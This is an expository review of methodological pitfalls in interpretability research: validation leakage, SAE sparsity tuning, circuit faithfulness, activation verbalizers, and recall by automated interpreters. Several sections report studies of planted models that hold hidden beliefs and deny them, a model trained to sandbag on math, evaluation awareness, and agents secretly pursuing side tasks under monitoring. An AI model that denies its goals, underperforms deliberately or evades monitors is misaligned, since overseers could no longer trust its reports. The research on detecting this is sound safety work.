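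A split that looks sound can also leak when researchers combine several runs. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. They tested whether steering vectors for general roles, such as a sceptic or a judge, reduce it as well as a vector built for the purpose. They divided 300 questions in half, chose each vector's strength from eight values on one half and measured its effect on the other. They repeated the tuning with five random seeds and kept the strength that was chosen most often.

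The tuning and test questions were separate within each seed. But the final strength depended on all five seeds, and 18 to 22 of the 150 test questions (12% to 15%) had been used for tuning under a different seed. Kelkar and colleagues disclose this overlap in a footnote and say that nobody has measured its effect.

The bound gives a rough limit. If $m$ of the $n$ test questions influenced a choice among $k$ strengths, the overlap can shift the average by at most

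$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\frac{m\ln k}{2}}$$

For $m = 22$, $n = 150$ and $k = 8$, this is about 0.03, or three percentage points in the share of sycophantic answers. In Gemma 2 27B, the three main role vectors lowered that share by 8.7 to 9.6 points, so the overlap is unlikely to explain the effect. The overlap could explain why the sceptic vector did slightly better than the purpose-built one (9.6 points versus 8.9).

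The choice of which roles to average probably mattered more. By another measure, how strongly the model prefers the sycophantic answer, the three roles achieved 68% of the purpose-built vector's effect on Gemma. Kelkar and colleagues had also tested a scientist and a contrarian, but dropped both from the average because the direction of steering that worked differed between their two models. Including them lowers Gemma's figure to 59%. Readers can calculate this lower figure only because the paper lists the dropped results in an appendix.

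### Sparsity and planted features

A researcher training a dictionary has to choose its L0, the average number of latents that fire on each token. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tested how much this choice matters using artificial activations with 50 planted features, about 11 of which fire at a time. With L0 set to 11, the dictionary learned the planted features. With L0 at 5, every latent mixed several features, and at 18, many latents were still correct but others were mixtures.

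Setting L0 even slightly too low can mix features that tend to occur together. This happened in a simpler example with five features, two of which fire at a time, when L0 was lowered from 2 to 1.8. If a dictionary can use too few latents at once, it reconstructs activations better when each latent also includes a little of the features that usually occur with its own.

Someone who knows the planted features can see that the correct L0 is 11. Everyone else usually relies on reconstruction error, which would lead them to reject the correct dictionary when L0 is too low. At an L0 of 5, the trained dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary built from the true features. At L0s of 1 and 2, the trained dictionary explained more than twice as much of the variance as the true one.

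If a paper compares two kinds of dictionary on a testbed, each at the sparsity that recovers the planted features best, it measures how well each could do with perfect tuning. A user who can't tune that well might get a different ranking. The result can also depend on which planted-feature score the researcher uses. In Chanin's audit of SAEBench, which included dictionaries trained on synthetic data, the score for whether latents fire at the right times peaked at a particular L0 for most designs, while the score for whether their directions match the planted ones stayed high at larger L0 values.

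Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a tuning signal that doesn't need planted features. If each latent tracks one feature, its direction should have little in common with most activations, because most features are absent from any given token. For $B$ activations $x_i$, a dictionary offset $b$ and latent directions $w_j$, they compute every projection

$$z_{ij} = (x_i - b)\cdot w_j$$

They then sort the projections from largest to smallest and take the one in position $nB$, where $n$ is larger than any plausible L0. A low value suggests that the latents are not mixing features. On the artificial activations, this value was lowest at the correct L0 of 11 for both choices of $n$ they tried.

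They also trained dictionaries on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. The value rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and dictionaries near that point did best on a set of more than 100 probing tasks. Many public dictionaries have an L0 below 100, which would make them too sparse.

The signal has its own settings, though. In one Gemma layer, the signal had a long, shallow stretch, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used the bend just before the sharp rise instead of the lowest value. The bend matched the best probing results. They also found that setting $n$ to about half the number of latents worked best. The probing results therefore influenced how they read the signal, so the agreement between the two is weaker evidence. A stronger test would fix $n$ and the rule for finding the bend, then apply both to a new model.

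### One probe for every test or the best probe for each

Natarajan and colleagues directly measured how much deception probes' scores can rise when the probes are chosen by the same scores used to evaluate them. They trained probes with many different pairs of honest and deceptive instructions, 16 of them aimed at particular kinds of deception, such as evasion or exaggeration. They chose a single probe using 50 validation examples set aside from each of three of the ten scoring datasets. Its mean AUC was 0.721, compared with 0.689 for the standard pair. When they instead used an oracle, which picked the best probe for each dataset by its score on that dataset, the mean was 0.797.

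Validation therefore produced a gain of 0.032, and the oracle produced a gain of 0.108. About 70% of the oracle's gain depends on knowing which probe suits which dataset. Nearly a third of it comes from one dataset, where the standard probe did worse than guessing and the best probe reached 0.697.

Some of the oracle's gain may also be luck, because the smallest dataset has only 27 honest and 27 deceptive responses. On a dataset of that size, the best of 16 independent probes would average an AUC of about 0.64 even if none of them carried any information. Natarajan and colleagues checked for this by choosing the best probe on half of each dataset and ranking all 16 on the other half. The chosen probe came first 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance, so the differences between probes are largely real. They report the chosen probe's rank on the second half but not its AUC, which would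 have shown how much of the 0.108 gain remained.

This check addresses luck but not oracle selection, because it still uses labelled examples from the dataset that supplies the score. A company monitoring a model might not know what kind of deception to expect. To test whether knowing the kind in advance would be enough, Natarajan and colleagues generated a new dataset for each of the 16 kinds. The matching probe beat the standard one on 12 of them but ranked in the top three on only eight. The score of 0.797 is therefore best read as an upper bound.

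Choosing by validation score can also keep a comparison between methods fair. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes built on dictionary latents add anything to ordinary probes. For each dataset, they chose the ordinary probe with the best validation score and recorded its test score. They then repeated the procedure with dictionary probes added to the candidates. Dictionary probes won on some datasets, but adding them did not consistently improve the test score. If the researchers had chosen by test score, adding dictionary probes could never have lowered the result, because adding candidates can't lower a maximum.

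### Tuning dictionaries on SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues offered SAEBench partly as a tool for tuning training settings and choosing the best dictionary for a task. A researcher who uses it that way is using it as validation data and needs other data for the final score. Chanin also found, in an audit of the suite, that many of its scores are too noisy to guide small decisions.

Chanin ran each evaluation five times on the same dictionary with different random seeds. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the five scores, two dictionaries scored once each have to differ by at least

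$$t\,s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

for the difference to be significant at the 5% level, where $t \approx 2.78$ allows for having only five runs. The table gives some of these thresholds. RAVEL tests whether changing latents can alter one fact about a thing, such as the country a city is in, without altering others. Spurious correlation removal tests whether deleting latents can stop a classifier from relying on an irrelevant cue.

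| Evaluation | Mean score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, leaving other facts unchanged as well | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, five latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, five datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL, changing the intended fact | 0.676 | 0.075 |

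Averaging several runs lowers the threshold. With five runs per dictionary, Chanin's formula gives about $1.5\,s$, although the paper's text gives roughly $1.0\,s$.

These thresholds cover only the noise from repeating an evaluation, and retraining the dictionary adds more. Chanin trained four variants of one design, differing in a single setting, with three training seeds for each, and scored ten snapshots from every run. Only seven of 34 metrics separated the variants by more than chance would explain. Four of the seven measured reconstruction, two were versions of sparse probing on the 113 datasets, and one came from RAVEL. On nine other metrics, each of the three seeds produced a different winner, so a researcher who trained each variant once would have picked a winner largely by its seed.

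With many metrics, it is also easy to find one that favours a preferred variant. The metrics ranked these four variants in nearly unrelated orders, with an average correlation of 0.08. If ten metrics ranked four equally good variants independently, any given variant would come first on at least one metric 94% of the time. Researchers should therefore choose the main metric before they compare variants.

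Reconstruction separated the variants most clearly, but when L0 is too low, incorrect dictionaries score better on it than correct ones. Karvonen and colleagues recommend comparing dictionaries across L0 values from 20 to 200, which prevents a researcher from reporting only the most flattering one. The top of that range is close to the value that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found best for Gemma-2-2b, so a comparison limited to that range could leave out the best dictionaries.

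### When the validation score favours the worse circuit

Keeping validation and test prompts apart isn't enough if the validation score measures the wrong thing. To test this for circuits, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, ran four circuit-finding methods 30 times each on four tasks in ordinary language models and ten tasks in small models with known circuits. They then compared pairs of circuits of the same size from the same method.

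For each circuit in a pair, they computed faithfulness on 100 validation prompts as how close the circuit's output probabilities were to the full model's. On 100 separate test prompts, they measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model, or how often it gave a valid answer if the task was to complete a later year. They counted a pair as misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness did worse on the test prompts. The table gives the share of misranked pairs for the ordinary language models, by what replaced the activations outside the circuit during validation.

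| Circuit-finding method | Activations from another prompt | Average activations | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| The same, with integrated gradients | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

No test prompt influenced the faithfulness scores, so the 13% to 24% in the first column of results don't involve test-set reuse. But these figures overstate how much the misrankings matter in practice. In the misranked pairs, the worse circuit agreed with the model an average of only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points less often. With 100 test prompts, some of these pairs may really be ties.

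Larger errors occurred when the validation and test procedures differed. In another experiment, Geng and colleagues generated circuits automatically by swapping some components of a published circuit for others. The test always replaced activations outside the circuit with those from another prompt. When validation replaced them with zeros instead, it misranked 53% of circuit pairs on the task of completing a later year. The circuit with the higher validation faithfulness did worse on the test by an average of 26 percentage points, which is far too much to be noise.

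Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to the replaced activations, because the parts of a circuit receive inputs they would not receive in the full model. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the original activations outside the circuits, which corrected the ranking in 96 cases. They tried up to 50 sets of activations per case and counted a success if any set worked on both the validation and test prompts, so the choice of set depended partly on the test prompts. This probably had little effect on the result, because restoring 80% of the eligible groups of connections already corrected 92 cases with at most ten tries.

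A researcher who wants a circuit that gives the same answers as the full model should choose it by its agreement with the model on validation prompts, using the same replacement method as the final test. If the choice of score is in doubt, it helps to check on a few known cases whether the validation score ranks circuits in the same order as the quantity the claim is about.

### Choices that change the finding

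Some settings affect both a circuit's score and what the circuit appears to show. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied seven choices in finding the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete a sentence with the right name, including the search method, the ablation method, the evaluation metric and the wording of the prompts. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale registered the analysis plan before the main run.

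The run covered 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit that passed the plan's threshold. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers it mostly used and how large it was. If $n_c$ of the $N$ combinations led to statement $c$, the chance that two different combinations led to different statements is

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

The chance of disagreement was 73.2%. The most common statement, from 41% of the combinations, described a large circuit mainly in the early layers. The next most common, from 28%, described a small circuit mainly in the late layers. Fixing the evaluation metric lowered the chance of disagreement to 59.4%, while fixing the random seed left it at 73.1%. Running the same analysis with more seeds would therefore have missed nearly all of the disagreement.

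Differences in circuit size account for some of this. When Mahale left size out of the statements and compared only circuits of the same size, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about the layers. Random circuits of the same sizes disagreed 38.2% of the time, so Mahale's circuits carry some information about the model. But Mahale's circuits also behaved differently from one another, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.015. By contrast, the circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues found differed in structure but did the same job. They varied the prompts, while Mahale also varied the search method and the metric, which may explain the difference.

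The exact percentages depend on which options Mahale included and how much weight each received. The threshold discarded 52% of the combinations, and one of the four metrics accounted for over half of those that remained. The study also covers only one small model and one task, so it can't show how often circuit findings change in general.

Testing on new prompts would not reveal that an analyst ran many combinations of settings and reported the one with the most appealing story, because the chosen circuit might do well on those prompts too. Fixing the combination before looking at any circuits protects against this. An analyst who has already tried several should report what share of them led to the same finding.

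## Checking that the method uses only information it is entitled to

Even if a researcher scores a method on data that was not used to fit it, the score can be misleading because the test items themselves may reveal the answer. Kapoor and Narayanan classify such a signal as an illegitimate feature in their taxonomy, with the example of using blood-pressure drugs to predict hypertension. The interpretability counterpart, inferred from their taxonomy, is a signal that raises a method's score in the test but would be missing in real use, or would make the method unnecessary there.

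Suppose a tool reads a model's activations and reports that the user is getting divorced. If the user's message says so, anyone could learn the same thing by reading it. Or suppose a tool finds a secret that researchers trained into a model. If their training left a mark that ordinary training wouldn't leave, the tool may rely on that mark and fail on a model that acquired its secret another way. An automated interpreter takes a similar shortcut when it recalls a published finding instead of working it out from the experiment.

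The basic check is to remove the model's internals, keep everything else in the test, and see whether the score survives.

### Comparing verbalizers with a model that reads only the text

A verbalizer is a language model that turns another model's activations into text. Verbalizers are appealing because they might reveal privileged information, which is information in the internal state of the model under study (the target) that nobody could get by prompting the target. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether two verbalization methods do this.

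The simpler method, Patchscopes, needs no training. It inserts the activation of a single token into the verbalizer while the verbalizer processes a question. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) first fine-tunes the verbalizer, or trains it further, to answer questions about activations. It then inserts the activations of every token in the input. In the main experiment, the target and the verbalizer started as copies of the same model.

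The questions asked for facts, such as the currency of a country named in the input. An answer counted as correct if the fact appeared in its first 20 tokens. For the control, Li and colleagues gave the same language model the input text and the question, but no activations. The table shows accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B on six kinds of fact, followed by the averages for Llama and a second model, Ministral 8B.

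| Fact | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| A food's country | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| An athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| An athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| A product's company | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| A star's constellation | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Average, Llama | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Average, Ministral | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

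Neither method beat the control on average, so a high score on these questions is not evidence that a verbalizer extracts privileged information. The result also doesn't prove that verbalizers can't extract it, because a verbalizer might read "dollar" from the target's activations on the same question that the control answers from the text.

The scores for Patchscopes are inflated because it makes one attempt for each layer of the verbalizer and is marked correct if the fact appears in any of them. A real user wouldn't know which attempt to believe, so this is a form of oracle selection. When Li and colleagues allowed only one attempt, from one layer of the target, Patchscopes' average accuracy on Llama was about 0.1.

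Equal averages can also hide differences on individual questions. Li and colleagues therefore used McNemar's test, which considers only the questions on which two methods disagree. If the verbalizer alone answers $b$ questions correctly and the control alone answers $c$, the statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

With $b = 20$ and $c = 8$, the test statistic is about 5.1, above the 5% cutoff of 3.84. By this test, LIT on Llama significantly outperformed the control on both questions about athletes. One possible reason is that the control tends to give long answers, which may not reach the fact within 20 tokens.

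### Reconstructing the text from the activations

A verbalizer that never receives the input text can still rely on it if the activations contain enough information to reconstruct it, a process called text inversion. To test whether this is possible, Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct a passage from its activations at one layer. They used this model to reconstruct the inputs of the fact questions, which it had not been trained on, and gave the reconstructed text and the question to an ordinary copy of Llama.

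With activations from every token, this two-step method averaged 0.64, the same as the control with the original text. LIT averaged 0.61 on activations from the same layer. With only one token's activation, the two-step method averaged about 0.3, lower than Patchscopes with an attempt at every layer but higher than Patchscopes with one attempt. Text inversion could therefore account for most of the verbalizers' performance, although the experiment can't show that they worked this way.

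The questions about athletes remain a partial exception, because LIT still did better on them than the two-step method. Short answers don't seem to explain the difference, since a model fine-tuned on the same questions and answers as LIT, but with text in place of activations, scored only 0.39 on athletes' sports when it read the reconstructed text.

### When the verbalizer and the target have learned different facts

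A verbalizer can also draw on facts it learned in its own training. If the activations reveal only that the input mentions the United States, the verbalizer can still supply "dollar". To test whether answers draw on the target's knowledge or the verbalizer's, Li and colleagues created PersonaQA, a set of fictional people with attributes such as a country of origin and a favourite food. They fine-tuned the target, but not the verbalizer, on biographies of these people and interviews with them.

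In one version, the attributes fit the stereotypes that the names suggest. LIT named the right country for 72% of questions, but the text-only control, which had learned nothing about these people, still scored 36%. When the researchers shuffled the attributes between people, LIT's score fell to 3% and the control's to 2%. The verbalizer's answers then matched the original, stereotypical attributes better than the ones the target had learned. In the last version, which used invented names and attributes, both verbalization methods scored zero on everything.

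A score of zero could mean that the target's activations didn't contain the facts. The researchers therefore made a larger set of invented people and fine-tuned the verbalizer on it too. They then compared a target that had learned about these people with one that had not. The table gives the average accuracy over six attributes.

| Who had learned about the people | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|
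| Target and verbalizer | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Verbalizer only | 0.27 | 0.37 |

Removing the target's knowledge didn't lower the scores, so the answers probably came from the verbalizer's own training. Li and colleagues say a faithful verbalizer should score zero in the bottom row. Guessing would score somewhat higher, because each attribute had at most ten possible values, but the comparison between the rows doesn't depend on the exact level of guessing.

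The experiment can't show how much a better verbalizer could have found. A linear probe trained directly on the target's activations averaged only 0.25, so the facts may have been hard to read by any method. The study also covers only models with about 8 billion parameters.

### How the makers of verbalizers have responded

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) had already responded to an earlier version of this criticism. They trained verbalizers on a wider mix of tasks, including predicting the text before or after an activation, and built their own PersonaQA test with shuffled attributes. They trained the verbalizer on the original model's activations, then applied it to a copy fine-tuned on the test's fictional people. The prompt contained only a person's name. Accuracy on the open-weight models rose from about 5% before training to about 14% after.

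Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35% accuracy, but the amount of verbalizer training made no clear difference there. Both results suggest that verbalizers can read some knowledge that isn't in the text. A control that applied the same verbalizer to the original model, which never learned about these people, would show how much of the accuracy was guesswork.

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tests the publicly released verbalizers for the Qwen3 models and attributes many of their apparent successes to text inversion. Much of a verbalizer's training is predicting tokens near the activation, so it can easily paraphrase nearby text.

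In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this shortcut from the training data. They had a language model split another model's written reasoning into two parts and write a question about the later part, meant to be hard to answer from the text of the earlier part but plausibly answerable from its activations. Replacing the old questions with these raised their benchmark score from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. They also compared a verbalizer with a text-only control on explaining why a model was about to backtrack. The verbalizer scored 1.26 out of 5 with one activation and 2.10 with the last 50, which was better than the control.

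In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a verbalizer together with a second model that has to rebuild the activation from the verbalizer's description. The descriptions sometimes quote the input word for word, but they can't reproduce all of it, because the training inputs were longer than the 500-token limit on descriptions. The researchers acknowledge that a language model with the full input would probably do well on all five of their accuracy tests. They use these tests only to compare verbalizers, which doesn't require privileged information.

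The researchers also tried to measure whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspects that it is being tested when it doesn't say so. The verbalizer reported suspicion more often on tests than on ordinary traffic, and less often after they rewrote test prompts to look more realistic. The text differs in both comparisons, so a model that saw only the text might produce the same pattern. The researchers also added a steering vector for this suspicion to the activations, and the verbalizer's reports of suspicion rose or fell with it. Because the prompts stayed the same, this experiment is better evidence that the verbalizer reads the activations.

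The cleanest design keeps the text fixed and changes the target model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies a verbalizer to three copies of a model, each fine-tuned to hint at a different secret word without ever saying it. All three copies process the same message, but the verbalizer gives a different answer for each. Text inversion can't explain the differences, since the text is the same. The verbalizer's own knowledge is also an unlikely explanation, because its training didn't include the fine-tuned copies. However, fine-tuning on a single secret word may make that word unusually easy to find.

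### Incriminating text in tests of deception probes

A deception probe can score well without detecting that the model believes one thing and says another. In many tests, a prompt tells the model to lie, so the probe can detect the instruction instead. It could also detect that the answer is wrong or contradicts an earlier statement.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) compared prompted lies with lies that came from training. The researchers fine-tuned 13 models to have a hidden belief or behaviour and to deny it when asked. One of them acts on the belief that the user is female. When it translates the user's sentence into French, it chooses feminine word forms and cites the user's gender in its written reasoning. Asked directly, it says it doesn't know the user's gender. Evidence that a model holds the hidden belief matters because a model may repeat a false statement without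 believing otherwise, in which case there is no lie to detect. The researchers found little evidence of contrary beliefs in seven existing families of planted models.

The tests covered two probes and a classifier that uses the model's output probabilities. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest answers, and chance is 0.50. The median balanced accuracy was between 0.81 and 0.85 on prompted lies, and between 0.50 and 0.65 on trained lies.

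That drop is consistent with the detectors relying on the instruction to lie, but there are other possible explanations. Trained lies may look different inside the model, or a threshold chosen for prompted lies may not suit trained ones. Researchers could test directly whether a detector relies on the instruction by including cases where the prompt tells the model to lie but it tells the truth. A detector that responds only to the instruction would flag these cases too.

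A language model that judged the written reasoning did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Cooney and colleagues attribute part of this result to how they selected the models. They had used the written reasoning to confirm that each model held its hidden belief, so the test included only models whose reasoning revealed that belief.

### Tests in which the transcript shouldn't reveal the lie

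In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built tests to exclude text cues. They trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts in which the text itself determines whether the model's final statement is false, for example because it contradicts a document the model has just read. They then tested the probes on falsehoods designed so that nobody could identify them from the transcript alone.

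The strongest of these tests uses eight planted models that deny a hidden goal. The researchers asked each model about its own goal and about goals it doesn't have, and removed the written reasoning before applying the probe. On five of the eight, their most flexible probe had an AUC between 0.904 and 0.997. On the two models with a secret belief about the user's gender, it was 0.81 and 0.83. In another comparison, two models gave the same denial, which was true of one and false of the other, and the probe reached an AUC of 0.995. Differences between the two models could explain that result, but the wording can't. The results within a single model can't be due to differences between models.

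Seven of the eight models came from Cooney and colleagues, who had found probes nearly useless on them. The scores aren't directly comparable, because balanced accuracy, unlike AUC, depends on a threshold. Hollinsworth and colleagues also kept only the lies that a monitor could detect from the reasoning and the honest denials that the monitor didn't flag. This makes the labels more reliable but may leave out the hardest cases.

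The eighth reported score, an AUC of only 0.63, was for a model trained to do badly on mathematics questions in English. The researchers suggest that this model may not believe it has a hidden goal when it denies having one. When they added an example of its deliberate failure to the transcript, the AUC rose to 0.93. But a careful reader could then also recognise the false denial from the transcript, so the higher score is not evidence of access to hidden knowledge.

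The other two tests exclude text cues less completely. One uses answers by Chinese models to politically sensitive questions, and every probe reaches an AUC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. But a different language model assigned the labels by reading the answers, so a reader who knows the history can detect the lie from the text. The test rules this out only for readers with the same censorship as the models.

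In one evaluation, a model gives the same answer to a multiple-choice question ten times out of ten. The researchers then add a hint that points to a different answer and compare responses that switch with responses that don't, excluding any that mention the hint. But if the hint itself stays in the transcript, a reader can still check whether the answer agrees with it.

Probes may be unnecessary even where the text reveals nothing. Hollinsworth and colleagues also asked each planted model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying the lie. Across the eight models, this measure had a median AUC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. The result supports the claim that the models carry information about their own lies, but it doesn't show that a trained probe is needed to extract it.

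### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Most of these tests use models with a planted behaviour, because nobody has a capable model with a known hidden goal that arose by itself. Researchers usually plant the behaviour by fine-tuning a model on many examples about a single topic. Minder, Dumas and colleagues showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) that this can make the topic easy to find, even when the model is processing something unrelated.

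They ran 33 planted models and the originals on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. For each of the first five token positions $j$, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h^{\text{fine-tuned}}_{ij} - h^{\text{original}}_{ij}\right)$$

Between 20% and 80% of the tokens most closely associated with this average difference were relevant to the planted topic. Adding the difference to the model's activations as it generated text also made the output resemble the fine-tuning data. If fine-tuning changed only how a model responds to questions about cakes, the difference should contain little about cakes.

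The researchers then gave these results to an automated investigator, which identified at least the broad topic in 91% of the planted models, using no more than five exchanges with each. An investigator that could only talk to the models did so in 39%, using 50 exchanges. A tool that detects such traces could therefore do very well on a testbed of planted models without being able to find hidden goals in general.

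Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. Because every training example concerns the same topic, the model can reduce its training loss by representing that topic all the time. Removing the trace worsened predictions on the fine-tuning data in all three models they tested and improved predictions on ordinary text in two of them.

Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the traces, and even one ordinary sample for every ten about the planted topic weakened them substantially. When the two were mixed in equal amounts, no investigator averaged above 2 out of 5, the grade for naming the broad topic. But mixing sometimes weakened the planted belief as well, especially in a small Llama model.

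Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) separated these two effects in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They built 61 planted models covering three harmless behaviours, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. They used a verbalizer to look for the behaviour in eight comparisons of mixed and unmixed training. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data made the behaviour harder to find in two comparisons and easier in two, and made little difference in the other four. Part of the reduction that Minder and colleagues observed may therefore have come from weaker behaviour.

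This weakens a common defence of planted testbeds. Karvonen and colleagues used secret-keeping models whose fine-tuning data were up to 90% ordinary conversation, partly to avoid readable traces. Mixing in that data may have helped, but it doesn't show that the secrets were as hard to find as natural ones would be.

Other ways of planting a behaviour had a larger effect. Szablewski and colleagues mixed some examples into a later stage of a model's normal training instead of adding a separate stage at the end. These models were usually among the hardest to interpret. The researchers also trained new models on the written answers of models with planted behaviours. A verbalizer identified the behaviour in the new models 16.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% for the directly trained ones. All the models in the study have about a billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

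Whether a naturally trained model would have similar traces probably depends on how it acquired the behaviour. Minder and colleagues found few or no traces after broad training for conversation, and weaker but partly detectable traces after training for a specialised field. A goal that emerged from varied training data would probably leave less to find than one planted with thousands of similar documents.

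There is some evidence, from a single case study, that verbalizers can help when nobody has planted the behaviour for the test. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a verbalizer mentioned the other language well before the model used it, and in one case before any plausible cue in the prompt. This led them to suspect that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they later found such examples in the data.

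The same researchers' audit of a planted model is harder to interpret. An investigator using their verbalizer found the cause of the model's misbehaviour without seeing its training data. But the verbalizer started as a copy of the planted model, so its weights already contained traces of the documents that described the cause. Starting from a copy would be legitimate in a real audit, because a company can copy the model it wants to investigate, but it leaves unclear whether the verbalizer's descriptions came from the activations or from those traces.

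### Arguing that a signal is legitimate

Whether a signal is legitimate depends on the claim it is used to support. Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weaker hope is that a detector can serve as one of several auditing tools, where it can be useful even if it responds to misbehaviour in general. The stronger hope is that it can support confident statements about a model's beliefs, such as a 95% probability that the model doesn't believe it has a certain goal. A probe that responds to incriminating text could satisfy the weaker hope but would be badly misleading as evidence about the model's beliefs.

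The table gives a suitable comparison for several claims.

| Claim | Legitimate signal | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A monitor catches harmful actions | Any text the monitor will have in use | The best affordable monitor that reads only text |
| A verbalizer reveals knowledge the target hasn't written down | The target's activations, but not text that settles the answer | The same text with a target that lacks the knowledge |
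| A tool finds what a supplier added by narrow fine-tuning | Traces of that fine-tuning | An investigator who can only talk to the model |
| A tool finds goals that arose in ordinary training | Signs that ordinary training would leave | Models with equally strong behaviour, planted in several ways |

To defend a method's use of a signal, a researcher should be able to explain where the signal comes from, why it will be present when the method is used, and why a simpler method couldn't exploit it equally well. If the researcher can't identify the signal, the comparison in the table at least limits how much of the score a shortcut could explain. For a fair comparison, the control needs the same background knowledge, the same room to answer, and similar effort spent on its prompt.

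The control should also have all the information a real competitor would have. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes as monitors for agents that secretly pursue a second task. The probes reached an AUC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that reads text. The claim is about harmful actions, so it doesn't matter whether the probes relied on incriminating text. But the researchers withheld the agents' written reasoning from the text monitors because future models may not reason legibly. The comparison supports using probes where that reasoning is unavailable or can't be trusted. A company that can read the reasoning today would need to give it to the text monitors before concluding that probes are better.

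## Checking the order in time of evidence, training and test

Information can also be illegitimate because of when it became available. To prevent temporal leakage in forecasts, Kapoor and Narayanan require that no test data be older than the training data. Their 2022 preprint marks temporal leakage in only two of its 20 reviews, those on software engineering and IT operations.

Most interpretability claims aren't forecasts, so the rule rarely applies to them exactly as written. The table sorts four cases by how closely they fit the rule. This sorting is an inference from the rule.

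| Case | Is the claim a forecast? | What is out of order |
|---|---|---|
| A probe is said to predict a model's answer, but reads activations from after the answer | Yes | The evidence is later than the outcome |
| A monitor validated on one version of a model is used on the next | Yes | The test is older than the model the claim covers |
| A language model explains a circuit after training on the paper that described it | No | The correct answers are older than the interpreter's training data |
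| An explanation of a latent relies on words after the token on which it fires | Usually not | The explainer reads text that the model had not yet processed |

The recalled circuit breaks the wording of the rule, since the test is older than the training data, but the harm comes from test answers in the interpreter's training data, not from the date. This is usually called contamination, and it resembles Kapoor and Narayanan's duplicates. A date rule can still prevent it, because a model can't have trained on a finding that hadn't yet been published.

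### An interpreter that already knew the circuit

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an automated interpreter on Claude Opus 4.1 and tested it on six published circuits. For each component, the interpreter received prompts for the task and some initial measurements. It then proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and revised its explanation, using an average of 14.2 tool calls per component. GPT-5, as judge, matched each explanation to one of the descriptions that human researchers had published.

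The interpreter looked competitive with the experts, although it usually didn't match them perfectly. A simpler version, in which Claude wrote its explanation in one pass from a fixed set of results, did about as well.

The researchers then asked Claude, without experimental results or web access, what it knew about the circuit for indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence with the right name. Its printed answer gives the published roles of 16 of the circuit's 18 attention heads, identified by layer and head number. It omits the two heads that make the right name less likely, and wrongly adds two heads to the group that detects repeated names. GPT-5 gave the correct roles for only about six heads.

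This would have been easy to miss, because Claude never mentioned recognising the task during the experiments and most of its explanations didn't use the original paper's terms. Its explanations were also imperfect, even though it could recite most of the answers.

Searching an agent's transcripts for signs of recall is a weak check. *ReproBAIT* (2026) used a language model to search the transcripts of agents rebuilding published biological AI tools for details that weren't in the supplied materials. The model flagged 7 of 72 attempts as clear recall and 17 as suggestive. One tool accounted for 17 of these 24 flags. But the model flagged more attempts when the agent had the tool's full paper (14 of 36) than when the agent had only the abstract (10 of 36), so some of the flagged details may have come from the paper rather than from recall.

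A direct recall test is better. Before any experiments, and in a separate conversation, the researcher gives the interpreter the name of the task and one example and asks for the components and their roles. Asking several times and scoring the answers with the same judge used for the real explanations gives a baseline for how well the interpreter can do without evidence.

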